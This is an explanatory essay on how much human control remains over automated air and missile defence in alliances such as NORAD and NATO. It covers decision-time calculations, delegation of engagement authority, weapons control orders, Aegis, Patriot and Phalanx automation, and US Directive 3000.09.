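# Human authority over automated threat response in shared defence systems

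## What a shared defence system is and how a decision to fire is made

A shared defence system is a network of sensors, command posts and weapons that two or more countries run or supply together to find and destroy aircraft, drones and missiles before they reach their targets. The United States and Canada have had one, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), since 1957. NATO has another, and the United States has various arrangements with Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states. Countries share defences because a radar in one country can often detect a missile bound for its neighbour before the neighbour's own radars do, and because few states can pay alone for satellites, long-range radars and several kinds of interceptor (the missile or other weapon launched to destroy an incoming one).

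The partners are rarely equals. Many of the smaller ones are middle powers, meaning states with significant military and diplomatic influence that still depend on a stronger ally for part of their defence. Morrison, Charron and Fergusson (2026) write in *Action-Reaction* that Canada, for example, cannot afford to defend itself independently, even though it has promised $38 billion over twenty years to modernise its contribution to NORAD. Such a state can lose control over the decision to fire both to the machines, which handle much of the threat response, and to the ally, which owns most of them.

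Command and control connects the parts of such a network. The term covers the people, procedures and software that turn sensor data into orders.

### One missile, from detection to launch

Armed forces divide the work in different ways. The sequence in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. For missile defence, a slightly finer division into eight steps is more useful. Much of the detail below comes from American doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017). Some of the procedures may have changed since then, but the order of events almost certainly has not.

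Suppose a hostile state fires a ballistic missile at an air base in a neighbouring country. The first step, detection, is automated. Satellites pick up the heat of the missile's engines, and the system issues a warning with the launch point and predicted area of impact. Ground radars rely on the satellite data to search the right part of the sky.

The second step is tracking. A radar echo is only a detection. Software or an operator has to evaluate it before it becomes a track, which is a digital record of one object that every unit can refer to by the same label. For a missile this fast, software normally does this. It also has to merge reports from several sensors, or one missile will appear on the screens as three. The result is a single moving track, ideally precise enough to aim a weapon.

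Next, a person or a machine labels the tracked object as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The label is based on the track and other evidence, such as where the object came from, whether it answers the coded radio query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer, and whether it keeps to the agreed air corridors. The launch point may be enough to identify a ballistic missile, but aircraft are much harder to identify. Patriot, an American ground-based system, and warships with the Aegis combat system can both assign the label automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that automatic identification saves work and time in a crowded sky, but can also lead to mistaken identity and to fire on friendly or civilian aircraft.

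Threat assessment determines an object's priority by comparing its predicted point of impact with a ranked list of places to defend. Software can make the comparison in an instant, but people drew up the list weeks or months before. American commanders keep two lists, one of everything critical and a shorter one of what they can protect, because they usually can't protect everything critical. If an ally's port is not on the shorter list, the ally has lost the argument for defending it before any attack begins.

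Then a person or software must choose a weapon, based on the missile's path, the launchers within reach and the stock of interceptors. This choice assigns a launcher to the target and sets the number of shots. Some interceptors, such as those of the American THAAD system, engage a missile at very high altitude, while others engage it when it is lower and closer. Software does the geometric calculations. Staff officers decide in advance how many interceptors a target is worth and what to do when stocks run low.

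The sixth step, authorisation, is where a recommendation is approved or refused. People reserve this step for themselves more often than any other. Whoever gives permission needs engagement authority, the recognised power to order fire on a particular target. American doctrine separates this from "commit authority", which only allows a unit to get ready, so a battery may have orders to follow a track and aim at it but still need further permission to fire. Engagement authority starts with a senior commander, who can keep it or pass it down, in some cases as far as a single battery.

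Launch is mechanical once the order is given, and nobody steers the interceptor by hand. Finally, sensors report the result, and software or an operator judges whether the target is gone. Where there is time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff favour "shoot-look-shoot", which means firing, checking the result and firing again only if necessary. This saves interceptors, but the defenders may have to repeat the decision with less time than before.

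The first five steps shape the decision made at the sixth. An officer who receives a track marked "hostile" with an interceptor assigned to it is judging a picture that software has largely assembled.

### Where the person stands

A second example illustrates the possible relations between person and machine. A radar detects a low, fast object that is heading for the air base and does not answer the radio query. The software labels it a hostile cruise missile, but it could be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

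With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves that engagement. The operator sees the track and the proposed interceptor and presses a key to approve the launch. If she hesitates or the line to her console fails, nothing launches, and if the software was right about the threat, the base is hit.

With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it in time. The screen may look the same apart from a countdown. If the software has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat and the operator does nothing, the system launches the interceptor and the pilot dies.

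With a human out of the loop, the system fires without anyone having the opportunity to stop it, and the operator learns of the engagement from the display. People made their decisions earlier, when they switched the system to that mode and set the criteria a track must meet to be fired on.

The US military uses a different vocabulary. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* roughly equates "semi-autonomous" weapons with a human in the loop and "operator-supervised" weapons with a human on the loop. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". That definition includes supervised weapons, so a battery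 can count as autonomous even when an officer is watching it and can stop it.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a broad standard that the Department of Defense kept when it updated its directive on such weapons in 2023. The department made an early exception to its caution for air defence. Its 2012 rules already allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that were too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The directive may soon change again, since a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

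The same hardware can also operate under different levels of human control. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. A change in settings or orders would move the drone from one category to another, and an outsider would see no difference.

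These categories also leave out whether the person can affect the outcome. If the operator on the loop has twelve seconds but needs twenty to reach the air traffic centre that could tell her about the broken transponder, she has a stop button but no grounds for pressing it. If she is in the loop instead, and her screen shows only the word "hostile", her approval adds a delay and a signature but no second judgement. Or she may have good grounds for doubt, but only an officer at another post, perhaps from another country, has the power to halt the engagement. A person controls the outcome only if a different judgement by her would have changed it. For that she needs time, information beyond the machine's own label, a working means of stopping the launch and the right to use it.

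The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that a commander given the job of identification must be able to do it in real time. They also note that participants in a network may not all see the same identifying information, because their data links and displays differ. An allied officer at a less well-equipped console could therefore have full authority and still know less than the person beside him.

So far the software has done fixed jobs within single steps. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through several steps and uses tools without instructions for each step. In missile defence, an agent might redirect a radar, assess the new data, compare launchers and give the commander a plan. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that command software able to pick targets and decide when to strike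 is an autonomous weapon, whatever it runs on. According to Just Security, it is less clear how present definitions would classify agents that propose courses of action to commanders. The CSIS argument seems right as far as it goes, because a rule about launchers will miss target selection that happens in the command post.

### Interception and nuclear retaliation

The same warning can lead to two decisions, whether to shoot the missile down and, if the attack looks nuclear, whether to strike back with nuclear weapons. According to Morrison and colleagues, NORAD's warnings support the defence against aircraft and cruise missiles and also give American leaders time to decide on a nuclear response. Strategists call defence of this kind deterrence by denial, because the attacker expects to fail, and the threat of retaliation deterrence by punishment, because the attacker expects to suffer.

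An interceptor is fired at an object already in the air, and if it works, the attack fails and perhaps nobody dies. A retaliatory strike kills people in another country in enormous numbers and cannot be undone. Delay also matters more for an interceptor, which may be useless if launched a minute late. Retaliation can still follow after the first warheads have landed, provided that the weapons and the leaders survive. For these reasons, a government that would never let a machine or a battery commander order a nuclear strike may let either of them launch an interceptor.

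Interceptors are still dangerous. The most obvious risk is shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft that someone has mistaken for a threat. Debris can also cause harm, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to consider how built-up the ground is beneath an interception. In a shared system, that ground may belong to a country that had no part in the order to fire. Shooting down a foreign aircraft can also widen a conflict, and American doctrine lets a senior commander keep engagement authority to prevent a junior one from widening a conflict by accident.

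Commanders weigh the risk of firing against the risk of holding fire. In a mass attack that might include nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that it may be necessary to act on less certain identification, at greater risk to friendly aircraft, so that nothing gets through. Two allies could reasonably disagree about whether to take that risk, especially if the aircraft belong to one and the attack is aimed at the other.

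### How countries share the system, and how much say they get

Countries combine their defences in three main ways. In the first, two countries staff one command. NORAD is the model, and Morrison and colleagues call it the only binational military defence organisation in the world. Canadians and Americans serve in one chain of command, and both governments hand over operational control of most of the critical forces it uses, as Charron, in *Golden Dome and Canada*, explains. (Golden Dome is the American programme, begun in 2025, for a layered defence of the US homeland.)

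In the second, which NATO uses, an alliance command directs forces that remain national. Charron considers NATO's air and missile defence immature, highly dependent on individual members' systems and not yet within one chain of command. Members may also opt out of parts of the common doctrine. In the 2026 edition of its air doctrine, NATO records France's refusal to adopt a provision that would let the alliance's supreme commander directly task aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons. Croatia has noted that its forces do not match the alliance's structure and that it lacks air and missile defence capabilities.

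The third way is for a country to host another state's sensors or interceptors. Pituffik Space Base, an American installation in Greenland, is an example, and Charron thinks it is a likely site for a future long-range radar. The owner usually operates the equipment and gives the orders. The host's influence comes from deciding whether the equipment may be there and sometimes when it may run. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that host-country concerns can keep important radars from transmitting in the period before a war.

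A country can take part in more than one of these systems at once, as Canada does in NORAD and NATO, but membership alone doesn't determine how much say it has. It may only share data, sending its radar tracks and receiving others. It may have a right to be consulted, which means the stronger partner must hear its view but can then go ahead regardless. A country with a veto can prevent a launch but can't order one. Only a country whose officer holds engagement authority can give that order. According to Charron, Canada's role in ballistic missile defence through NORAD is limited to warning of an incoming missile, and NORAD has no say in defeating it, which is an American task alone.

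The degree can also vary with the subject and the moment. A host might have a veto over the site of a battery, a right to consultation about the list of defended places, and only a data feed once missiles are in the air. A veto is particularly hard to use when time is short. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that local host-country commanders may lack the authority to speak for their governments, even when partners are negotiating the rules of engagement (advance orders on when force may be used and who may authorise it), and that national approval of those rules can take a long time. If an ally's commander must call the capital before using a veto, and the missile lands in six minutes, the ally is in much the same position as the operator with twelve seconds and a stop button. The ally would have to use its influence beforehand, on the rules and the settings, or put someone at the console who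 can veto an engagement without asking the capital.

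## How much time there is to decide

A stop button or a veto is only useful if some time remains after the sensors and the interceptor have used their share. The amount is a subtraction:

*Decision time = time until impact or escape − the interceptor's flight time − the time for detection, tracking and communication.*

For most defences the deadline is impact. A defence that tries to hit a long-range missile in the boost phase, the first minutes of flight while its engines burn, has an earlier deadline. It must stop the engines before the missile is fast enough to coast to its target.

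Suppose a radar first picks up a missile 25 km away, flying straight at the air base at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in about 83 seconds. If the interceptor's flight and the various delays take 20 seconds in total, the operator has about 63 seconds to look at the track, call another post and decide. At 900 metres per second the missile arrives in under 28 seconds, which leaves her about 8. The missile is three times as fast, but she has only an eighth of the time, because the interceptor's flight and the delays still take 20 seconds. At 1,250 metres per second the missile arrives in 20 seconds, so she has no time to decide.

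Earlier detection helps most in this example. If the radar detects the faster missile at 50 km, she has about 36 seconds instead of 8, whereas halving the delays and the interceptor's flight time would give her only 18. Real engagements are more complicated because the flight time depends on where the interceptor meets the missile. Waiting lets a defender intercept the missile closer in, but it probably leaves no time for a second shot, and the debris falls nearer to what the defender is protecting.

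### Cruise missiles and warheads in space

Many cruise missiles fly at about the slower of those speeds, and they fly low, so the curve of the Earth hides them from a ground radar until they are close. The US Congressional Budget Office studied defences of the American homeland against them in *National Cruise Missile Defense*. It found that radar range mattered most to how well such a defence would work, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021). Civilian traffic makes the problem worse. The office warns, in a passage quoted by the news site ExecutiveGov, that someone must positively identify a target as a threat before firing, and that any delay in doing so could leave even advanced battle management systems "hard-pressed to respond in time".

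Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one type of radar that sees beyond the horizon, which Australia already uses and Canada plans to build, could give hours of warning. To give an hour's warning of a missile travelling at 300 metres per second, this radar would have to detect it about 1,080 km away. The radar would not show the threat in detail, so its warning alone wouldn't be enough to decide whether to fire. But people would have time to send a fighter to look, move airliners out of the way or telephone an allied government.

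Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are far faster but come from much further away. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that a flight from North Korea to Boston takes about 40 minutes. The engines burn for three to five minutes, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30, and its descent through the atmosphere takes less than one. *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004) allows 20 to 25 minutes for observing and intercepting a warhead in mid-flight. The American interceptors in Alaska and California reach about 7.2 km per second and could cover some 4,300 km in ten minutes, which would leave 10 to 15 minutes for tracking and the decision.

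In mid-flight missile defence, people can decide after they have seen the attack. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) describes a defence that commits its first interceptors only after several kinds of sensor have assessed the attack, and that can in principle fire again. In a typical engagement it describes, permission to release interceptors comes after the radars have established a track.

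However, a commander could spend ten minutes on the decision and still know little more than at the start. A missile can release decoys along with its warhead, and the American Physical Society doubts that the present system can tell them apart. The defenders would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not identify, and with 44 interceptors they would run out after eight to eleven objects. Shoot-look-shoot, which means checking whether the first shots hit before firing more, could make the stock last longer, but the American military has never tested this system that way.

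### The boost phase

Decoys are the main reason to hit a missile earlier, while it is still a single object with a bright flame. The 2025 study tested this idea on models of two North Korean ICBMs, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns out much sooner. All times below are measured from launch. A firing solution is an estimate of the missile's path accurate enough to aim an interceptor.

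| | Hwasong-15 (liquid) | Hwasong-18 (solid) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| Firing solution available | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest interception that protects the whole continental United States | 260 s | 145 s |
| Left for the decision and the interceptor's flight | 195 s | 100 s |

The interceptor usually has to start at least 500 km from the point where it meets the missile, because ships and drones must keep clear of North Korean defences. The faster of the study's two model interceptors takes 50 seconds to reach 5 km per second. If it accelerates steadily, it needs about 125 seconds to cover 500 km, which leaves a decision time of minus 25 seconds against the solid-fuel missile. The same calculation leaves 70 seconds against the liquid-fuel missile, but the interceptor needs that time to cover extra distance if the missile is bound for Boston, because it then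 flies inland over China, away from any ship or drone. The study found a strip of sea from which the 5 km per second interceptor could still catch this missile if launched as soon as a firing solution existed. The slower model, at 4 km per second, could not catch it from any safe position.

A missile aimed at Los Angeles is easier to intercept, and the defenders might have some time to think, but North Korea would be unlikely to choose a direction of fire that favours them.

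In these studies, "decision time" covers all the time after the first estimate of the missile's path, including the time needed to find out whether the object is an ICBM, another kind of missile or a trick, and to check that the defence is working. Software also needs some of that time, so an allowance of 30 seconds might leave a person with ten.

Allowing 30 seconds to decide shortens the reach of the faster interceptor by about 120 km against the Hwasong-15. Against the Hwasong-18 it shortens it by 135 km, which leaves no usable place to put the interceptor. Interceptors in orbit, which the United States wants for Golden Dome, avoid the problem of geography, but allowing time to decide requires many more of them, because most are on the wrong side of the Earth at any moment. According to the American Physical Society, a defence against ten Hwasong-15s launched together needs about 4,000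 orbiting interceptors with no decision time and 5,500 with 30 seconds. For ten Hwasong-18s the number rises from 16,000 to 36,000. The study's cost estimates work out at roughly $20 million to $33 million per interceptor, so the extra 30 seconds would cost $30 billion to $50 billion in the Hwasong-15 case. Those prices date from 2012 and rockets have become much cheaper to launch since, so the true figure could be a tenth of that. The numbers of interceptors are optimistic, since they hold only if every interceptor works and the attacker uses no countermeasures.

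The two earlier studies reached much the same conclusion. Barton and colleagues, whose report first appeared in 2003, found that in most situations the defence would have to fire within a few seconds of confirming the launch of a large rocket, so the decision would be "almost automatic". There would be no second decision, because too little time would remain for another shot. The National Research Council assumed burn times of 250 seconds for liquid fuel and 180 for solid. It estimated that protecting Alaska and the western third of the country would require intercepting North Korean missiles by about 230 and 150 seconds respectively. The agreement between the studies is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because three people, David Barton, Frederick Lamb and William Priedhorsky, worked on both of the society's studies, and the newer one uses the older one's method for counting orbiting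 interceptors. Still, the basic timings come from rocket physics, and they would have to be wrong by a lot for the defence to have ample time.

Burn time has the largest effect. Switching from liquid to solid fuel removes 95 of the 195 seconds, and Barton and colleagues thought a missile with a boost phase of two minutes or less would be practically impossible to intercept. Detection has the second-largest effect. Barton and colleagues assumed modern satellites, and calculated that the older American warning satellites would take 30 seconds longer to produce a firing solution. Better sensors and machine learning might save time, according to the 2025 study, but nobody has yet worked out how much.

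Faster interceptors also allow more time to decide. In the 2003 calculations, operators using an interceptor that reached 6.5 km per second, based in Russia or the Sea of Japan, could wait up to about 40 seconds before launching it and still catch a liquid-fuel missile from North Korea. A similar margin against a solid-fuel missile would require an interceptor that reached 10 km per second, one and a half times the speed of a typical ICBM, and nobody had built one that fast.

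A well-placed country's consent to host interceptors can sometimes add more decision time than building faster ones. Barton and colleagues found that, against liquid-fuel missiles from Iran, interceptors in the Persian Gulf would allow about 15 seconds of decision time at 10 km per second, a speed at the limit of what anyone can build. Interceptors with a speed of 6.5 km per second would allow about 30 seconds if they could be based in Turkmenistan or on the Caspian Sea.

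### Many targets at once

The examples so far have involved one missile per defender. Suppose instead that 40 tracks appear together. A supervisor who spends 5 seconds on each, barely enough to read the label and the predicted point of impact, needs 200 seconds to check them all. In the 63 seconds of the first example, she could check only 12, leaving 28 unchecked. Four supervisors could check all 40 in that time if they divided the tracks evenly and without overlap. With 8 seconds, each supervisor could check only one track, so the job would take 40 people.

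The load is lighter if the missiles arrive one after another. One person can in principle keep up with a new track every 5 seconds, though probably not for long. She could also approve a whole group at once, such as everything from a known launch site in the last minute, but then she will not notice an airliner that the software included by mistake. Or the software could show her only the doubtful tracks. If there are six of those, she needs 30 seconds and has time to spare. But the software then chooses which six she sees, so she never sees an airliner that it labels hostile with high confidence.

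### Whether speed rules out a human decision

People who build or support these systems often say that modern attacks are too fast for human decision-making. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, argue in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026) that in a large attack on the United States, software would have to match interceptors to missiles within seconds, with "no time for a human decision on each shot". They give no calculation, but the calculations above mostly support their claim for the boost phase and for large raids. At 5 seconds a track, one person would need nearly three hours to get through 2,000 tracks.

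The claim fails for a few warheads in mid-flight, where people have minutes to decide, and for cruise missiles that a long-range radar has found early. It also poorly explains some recent failures. Gopalaswamy and Dant themselves describe drones flying over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. The base detected them and had more than two weeks to respond, but it could not establish what they were there for, and nobody had the authority to act.

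Removing the human decision doesn't always make a defence workable. The National Research Council judged most boost-phase schemes infeasible even with no delay for permission to fire, because the interceptors could not reach the missiles in time. Such a defence would gain more from additional or closer interceptors than from the few seconds saved by not waiting for permission.

Where the claim does hold, people still decide, but earlier. The National Research Council says that the national leadership must authorise the commander on the spot, before an attack, to fire as soon as the sensors detect a missile. This is called pre-delegation. The plans for one cancelled American boost-phase interceptor worked this way. When combat was expected, a higher headquarters would have sent the battery rules of engagement that left it free to fire, and the battery's software would then have evaluated the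 missile and launched the interceptor.

Early decisions rest on less information. A satellite launcher and an ICBM can look alike in their first minutes, so according to Barton and colleagues the defence would often have to shoot at every rocket that nobody had declared harmless beforehand. Human judgement would then fall to whoever receives notices of space launches, perhaps days ahead, and if a notice went astray, the defence could shoot down a rocket carrying another country's satellite. Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend Israel's Home Front Command as an example, because it can warn civilians within seconds of a radar detection using rules that people wrote in advance and rehearsed against thousands of real launches. But a false alarm in that system sends people to shelters unnecessarily, whereas interceptors launched by mistake at a North Korean rocket would fly over China, and those that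 missed would come down there or in Russia.

A successful interception can still leave the warhead intact and cause it to fall short of its target. For a missile fired from North Korea at the United States, the American Physical Society lists Canada among the places where the warhead might explode. Barton and colleagues calculated that keeping it off the territory of friends and allies would sometimes require hitting the missile within a window of 5 to 10 seconds, if such precise timing were possible. A Canadian officer could not argue for a different window while the missile was climbing, so Canada would have to raise the matter months or years earlier, when engineers and commanders were setting the rules for the interception.

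## How authority is delegated to commanders and to machines

A head of government can't approve every interceptor launch in the seconds that many defences allow, so leaders delegate the authority to fire in advance, through written orders. The last officer to receive that authority can delegate part of it to software by choosing a setting.

### From the head of government to the battery

In the United States, the president and the secretary of defence approve the basic rules and give a mission to a regional commander, usually a four-star officer. Under that officer, an area air defence commander writes the air defence plan and can delegate engagement authority to the commander of a smaller region or sector, who can pass it to a battalion, a battery or the captain of a ship. Most allies have a similar chain, with a prime minister and a defence minister at the top and fewer officers in between.

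Leaders can delegate more for some targets than for others. A government might let any battery commander fire at a ballistic missile, require a regional commander's approval for a foreign military aircraft, and leave a hijacked airliner to the defence minister. The decision to fire at a missile is the easiest to delegate because a missile has no crew, leaves little time to respond and rarely resembles anything harmless as it descends. Shooting down an airliner by mistake would kill hundreds of people, and there may be half an hour to reach the minister.

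The orders also determine how often a battery must seek approval to fire. In American doctrine, centralised control means that a higher post assigns each target. Under decentralised control, the battery picks its own targets within the rules, and the higher post intervenes only to prevent a mistake or to stop two batteries from firing at the same object. A battery that loses contact continues under its last orders. Centralised control resembles having a human in the loop, and decentralised control resembles having a human on the loop, but with a junior officer in place of the machine.

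Pre-delegation lets commanders act at short notice. Suppose a prime minister signs an order that lets battery commanders shoot down any ballistic missile predicted to land on national territory during the next 30 days. (Japan has kept a standing order of roughly this kind in force for years.) On the tenth day a missile appears, a battery fires within a minute, and the prime minister hears about it afterwards. She made the decision ten days earlier, when she could not know whether the missile would be a test gone astray or the start of a war. She can cancel the order only as fast as a message can reach the battery, so the expiry date matters. Without one, the order might outlast the crisis that justified it.

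### Rules of engagement

The standing American rules of engagement allow a unit to fire in self-defence against a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, so a pilot need not wait for the other aircraft to shoot first. In either case, a commander has the right and the duty to defend the unit, even if the chain of command above has broken down. A senior authority can also declare a whole enemy force hostile, after which a unit only has to identify a target as belonging to that force before firing.

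A hostile act is usually easy to see, but an officer has to infer hostile intent, for example from a fast descent towards a warship, a radar locked on to aim a weapon, or silence after repeated radio warnings. Software can't use "hostile intent" as an instruction, so somebody has to translate it into measurable criteria. The rule might cover any unidentified aircraft flying below 300 metres, faster than 200 metres per second, outside every air corridor and towards the base. A damaged friendly jet taking the shortest way home could meet all of these criteria. Whoever chooses the numbers therefore interprets the rules of engagement for every operator who later relies on those numbers, and may well be an engineer or a staff officer the operators have never met.

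Planners also assign friendly aircraft corridors and heights where batteries should expect them. A commander can declare a zone around an especially valuable place, such as a command post, where batteries may fire at anything they have not recognised as friendly. In a shared system, such a zone might extend over a neighbour's territory or across an airline route, so the neighbour has good reason to want a say in its boundaries and when it takes effect.

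### One aircraft under three orders

Within these rules, a commander tightens or loosens control through a weapons control order, which applies to a particular area and period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use three orders: hold, tight and free. The target in the table is again the low, fast object heading for the air base that does not answer the radio query.

| Order | When a battery may fire | What happens to the unidentified aircraft |
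|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | In self-defence or on a specific order | The battery tracks it and waits, unless it attacks or a higher post orders fire |
| Weapons tight | At targets positively identified as hostile | The battery waits for more evidence, such as a take-off from an enemy airfield |
| Weapons free | At targets not positively identified as friendly | The battery may fire at once |

If the aircraft is friendly and has a broken transponder, its pilot is fairly safe under hold and tight but in great danger under free. If it is a cruise missile, the base is safest under free. The radar picture is the same in every row, but missing evidence is a reason not to fire under tight and a reason to fire under free. A commander who changes the order for a region therefore changes the outcome for every doubtful track in it without looking at any of them.

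Commanders can set different orders for different kinds of target, such as free for ballistic missiles and tight for aircraft. This helps only if the battery can tell them apart. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe the attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, on 28 January 2024. An attack drone arrived just as a friendly drone was returning, no interceptor was fired, and three soldiers died. A looser order might have saved them, but it would also have put friendly drones at risk for as long as it was in force.

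### What Aegis, Patriot and close-in guns do by themselves

The exact settings of these systems are secret, but the general division of work is public.

| System | What people set beforehand | What it can do in automatic mode | What the operator can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (warships) | Rules on speed, height, heading, area and identity, and the response to each | Match tracks to the rules, choose a weapon and launch it | Single engagements, a rule, or all firing |
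| Patriot (ground batteries) | Identification criteria, defended places, shots per target, and a mode for each kind of target | Rank the threats and launch at those that qualify | Single engagements, or automatic mode itself |
| Phalanx (close-in ship gun) | Speed limits, arcs where the gun must not fire, and the mode | Search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and check the result | The gun, until it has fired |

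An Aegis crew writes if-then rules called "doctrine statements". One rule might launch automatically at sea-skimming missiles from the east, while another only recommends a response to aircraft and waits for an officer to decide. A ship can therefore require human approval to engage one target (a human "in the loop") while it engages another automatically under human supervision (a human "on the loop").

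Patriot allows a similar split. A crew can set it to automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft, where it recommends a target and an operator has to order the launch. The split depends on the software classifying targets correctly, since a plane misclassified as a missile is handled in automatic mode. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft.

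Phalanx leaves the least to the operator. It is a rapid-firing gun that covers roughly the last mile around a ship, and a missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses a mile in a little over five seconds. The gun checks whether an object is closing, whether it could hit the ship, and whether its speed is within limits the crew has set. It does not send the radio query that would identify a friendly aircraft. The crew mainly decides whether to have the gun in automatic mode at all, for instance while the ship's own helicopter is coming in to land.

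The options for stopping a shot after firing depend on the weapon. Nobody can recall shells from a gun, but some missiles can be destroyed in flight. American doctrine distinguishes "cease fire", which stops new shots but lets missiles already in flight continue, from "hold fire", an emergency order that includes destroying those missiles if possible.

Suppose the captain of a destroyer switches on a rule that makes the ship fire automatically at anything lower than 100 metres, faster than 250 metres per second and approaching from the east. Over the next 40 minutes six objects meet those conditions, and the ship fires at all six without anyone making a further decision. To make her one decision well, the captain had to consider everything that might come from the east while the rule was on, including aircraft whose plans she hadn't seen. She can predict fairly well what the ship will fire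 at if she limits the rule to half an hour and a narrow arc, but if she leaves it on for a week in a busy strait, she will be authorising engagements she never imagined.

Golden Dome would extend this kind of decision to the defence of a continent. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that its command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system then takes on, and what happens once an adversary learns what triggers the change. The government has paid for interceptors, satellites and launches, but they have found no contract for the rule that connects sensor to shooter.

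Their question about the trigger seems the most important to me of these in practice.

An officer who raises the level of automation has made a decision and can answer for it. If software raises the level once the number of tracks passes a threshold, the human decision was the choice of threshold, and an attacker with enough cheap decoys could trigger the increase.

### Langley: detection without authority

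The drone flights over Langley in December 2023 show the opposite problem. The base did not need to respond at machine speed, but it still could not act. A commander always has the right of self-defence, so Gopalaswamy and Dant's claim that nobody had the authority is probably too broad. The Air Force's public statement in 2024 confirmed repeated incursions in December and said that none appeared to show hostile intent, although anything in restricted airspace could endanger flying. On that account, the drones had given no grounds for self-defence, and the base lacked permission to bring them down for trespassing alone.

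At home, American forces also work under domestic law. Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code lets the military act against drones that threaten certain facilities, and commanders at a base in a populated area have to consider where a drone or a stray shot would land. These limits don't apply in the same way to a battery in a war zone, so Langley is weak evidence about missile defence in general. It does show that better sensors and faster software are of little use when the rules don't cover the object detected.

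Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has since tried to remove some of the delay. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026), he signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 telling officials to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if an approving office has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days. The department issued a "corrected copy" in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

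These changes concern equipment approval. According to the Pentagon's announcement, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memorandum does not change the rules for operational use, including those under section 130i. A base in Langley's position might now get a jammer sooner, but its commander would have no new grounds for using it.

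### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main American policy on delegating such decisions to machines. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is broad enough to allow a captain to make one judgment and then let the ship fire six times.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets some practical requirements for meeting that standard. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for input. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to turn its functions on and off. People who authorise, direct or operate it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, so an officer who switches on an automatic mode remains answerable for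 how she uses it.

The definitions determine which weapons face the strictest scrutiny. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise targets and time the shot, as long as an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group of targets. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. A weapon is therefore semi-autonomous if its operator approves fire on "those four missiles", and autonomous if the operator approves fire on "any cruise missile from the north".

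Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The supervised air defences that the Department of Defense has allowed since 2012 are exempt when used for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The 2012 policy barred them from selecting people as targets, and the 2023 version limits their targets to equipment ("materiel"), which presumably includes crewed bombers.

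The revision also widened the exemption to cover weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and "networked defense", in which the weapon is somewhere other than the base it protects. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the first change makes some armed robots easier to develop. The second matters more for shared systems, because a battery in a host country could defend an American base over the border, using another state's radar, and still avoid the senior review. Orbiting interceptors that protect a whole continent would be harder to describe as local defence, so an autonomous version would probably need the review.

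An exempt weapon must still pass tests and a legal review, and officials must document why the exemption applies. Regional commanders need fresh approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. The exemption depends on supervision, which the U.S. Department of Defense defines by the weapon's design. The design must let operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive sets no minimum number of seconds, so a weapon could meet the definition on paper even if its operator had a stop button but no time to judge whether to use it.

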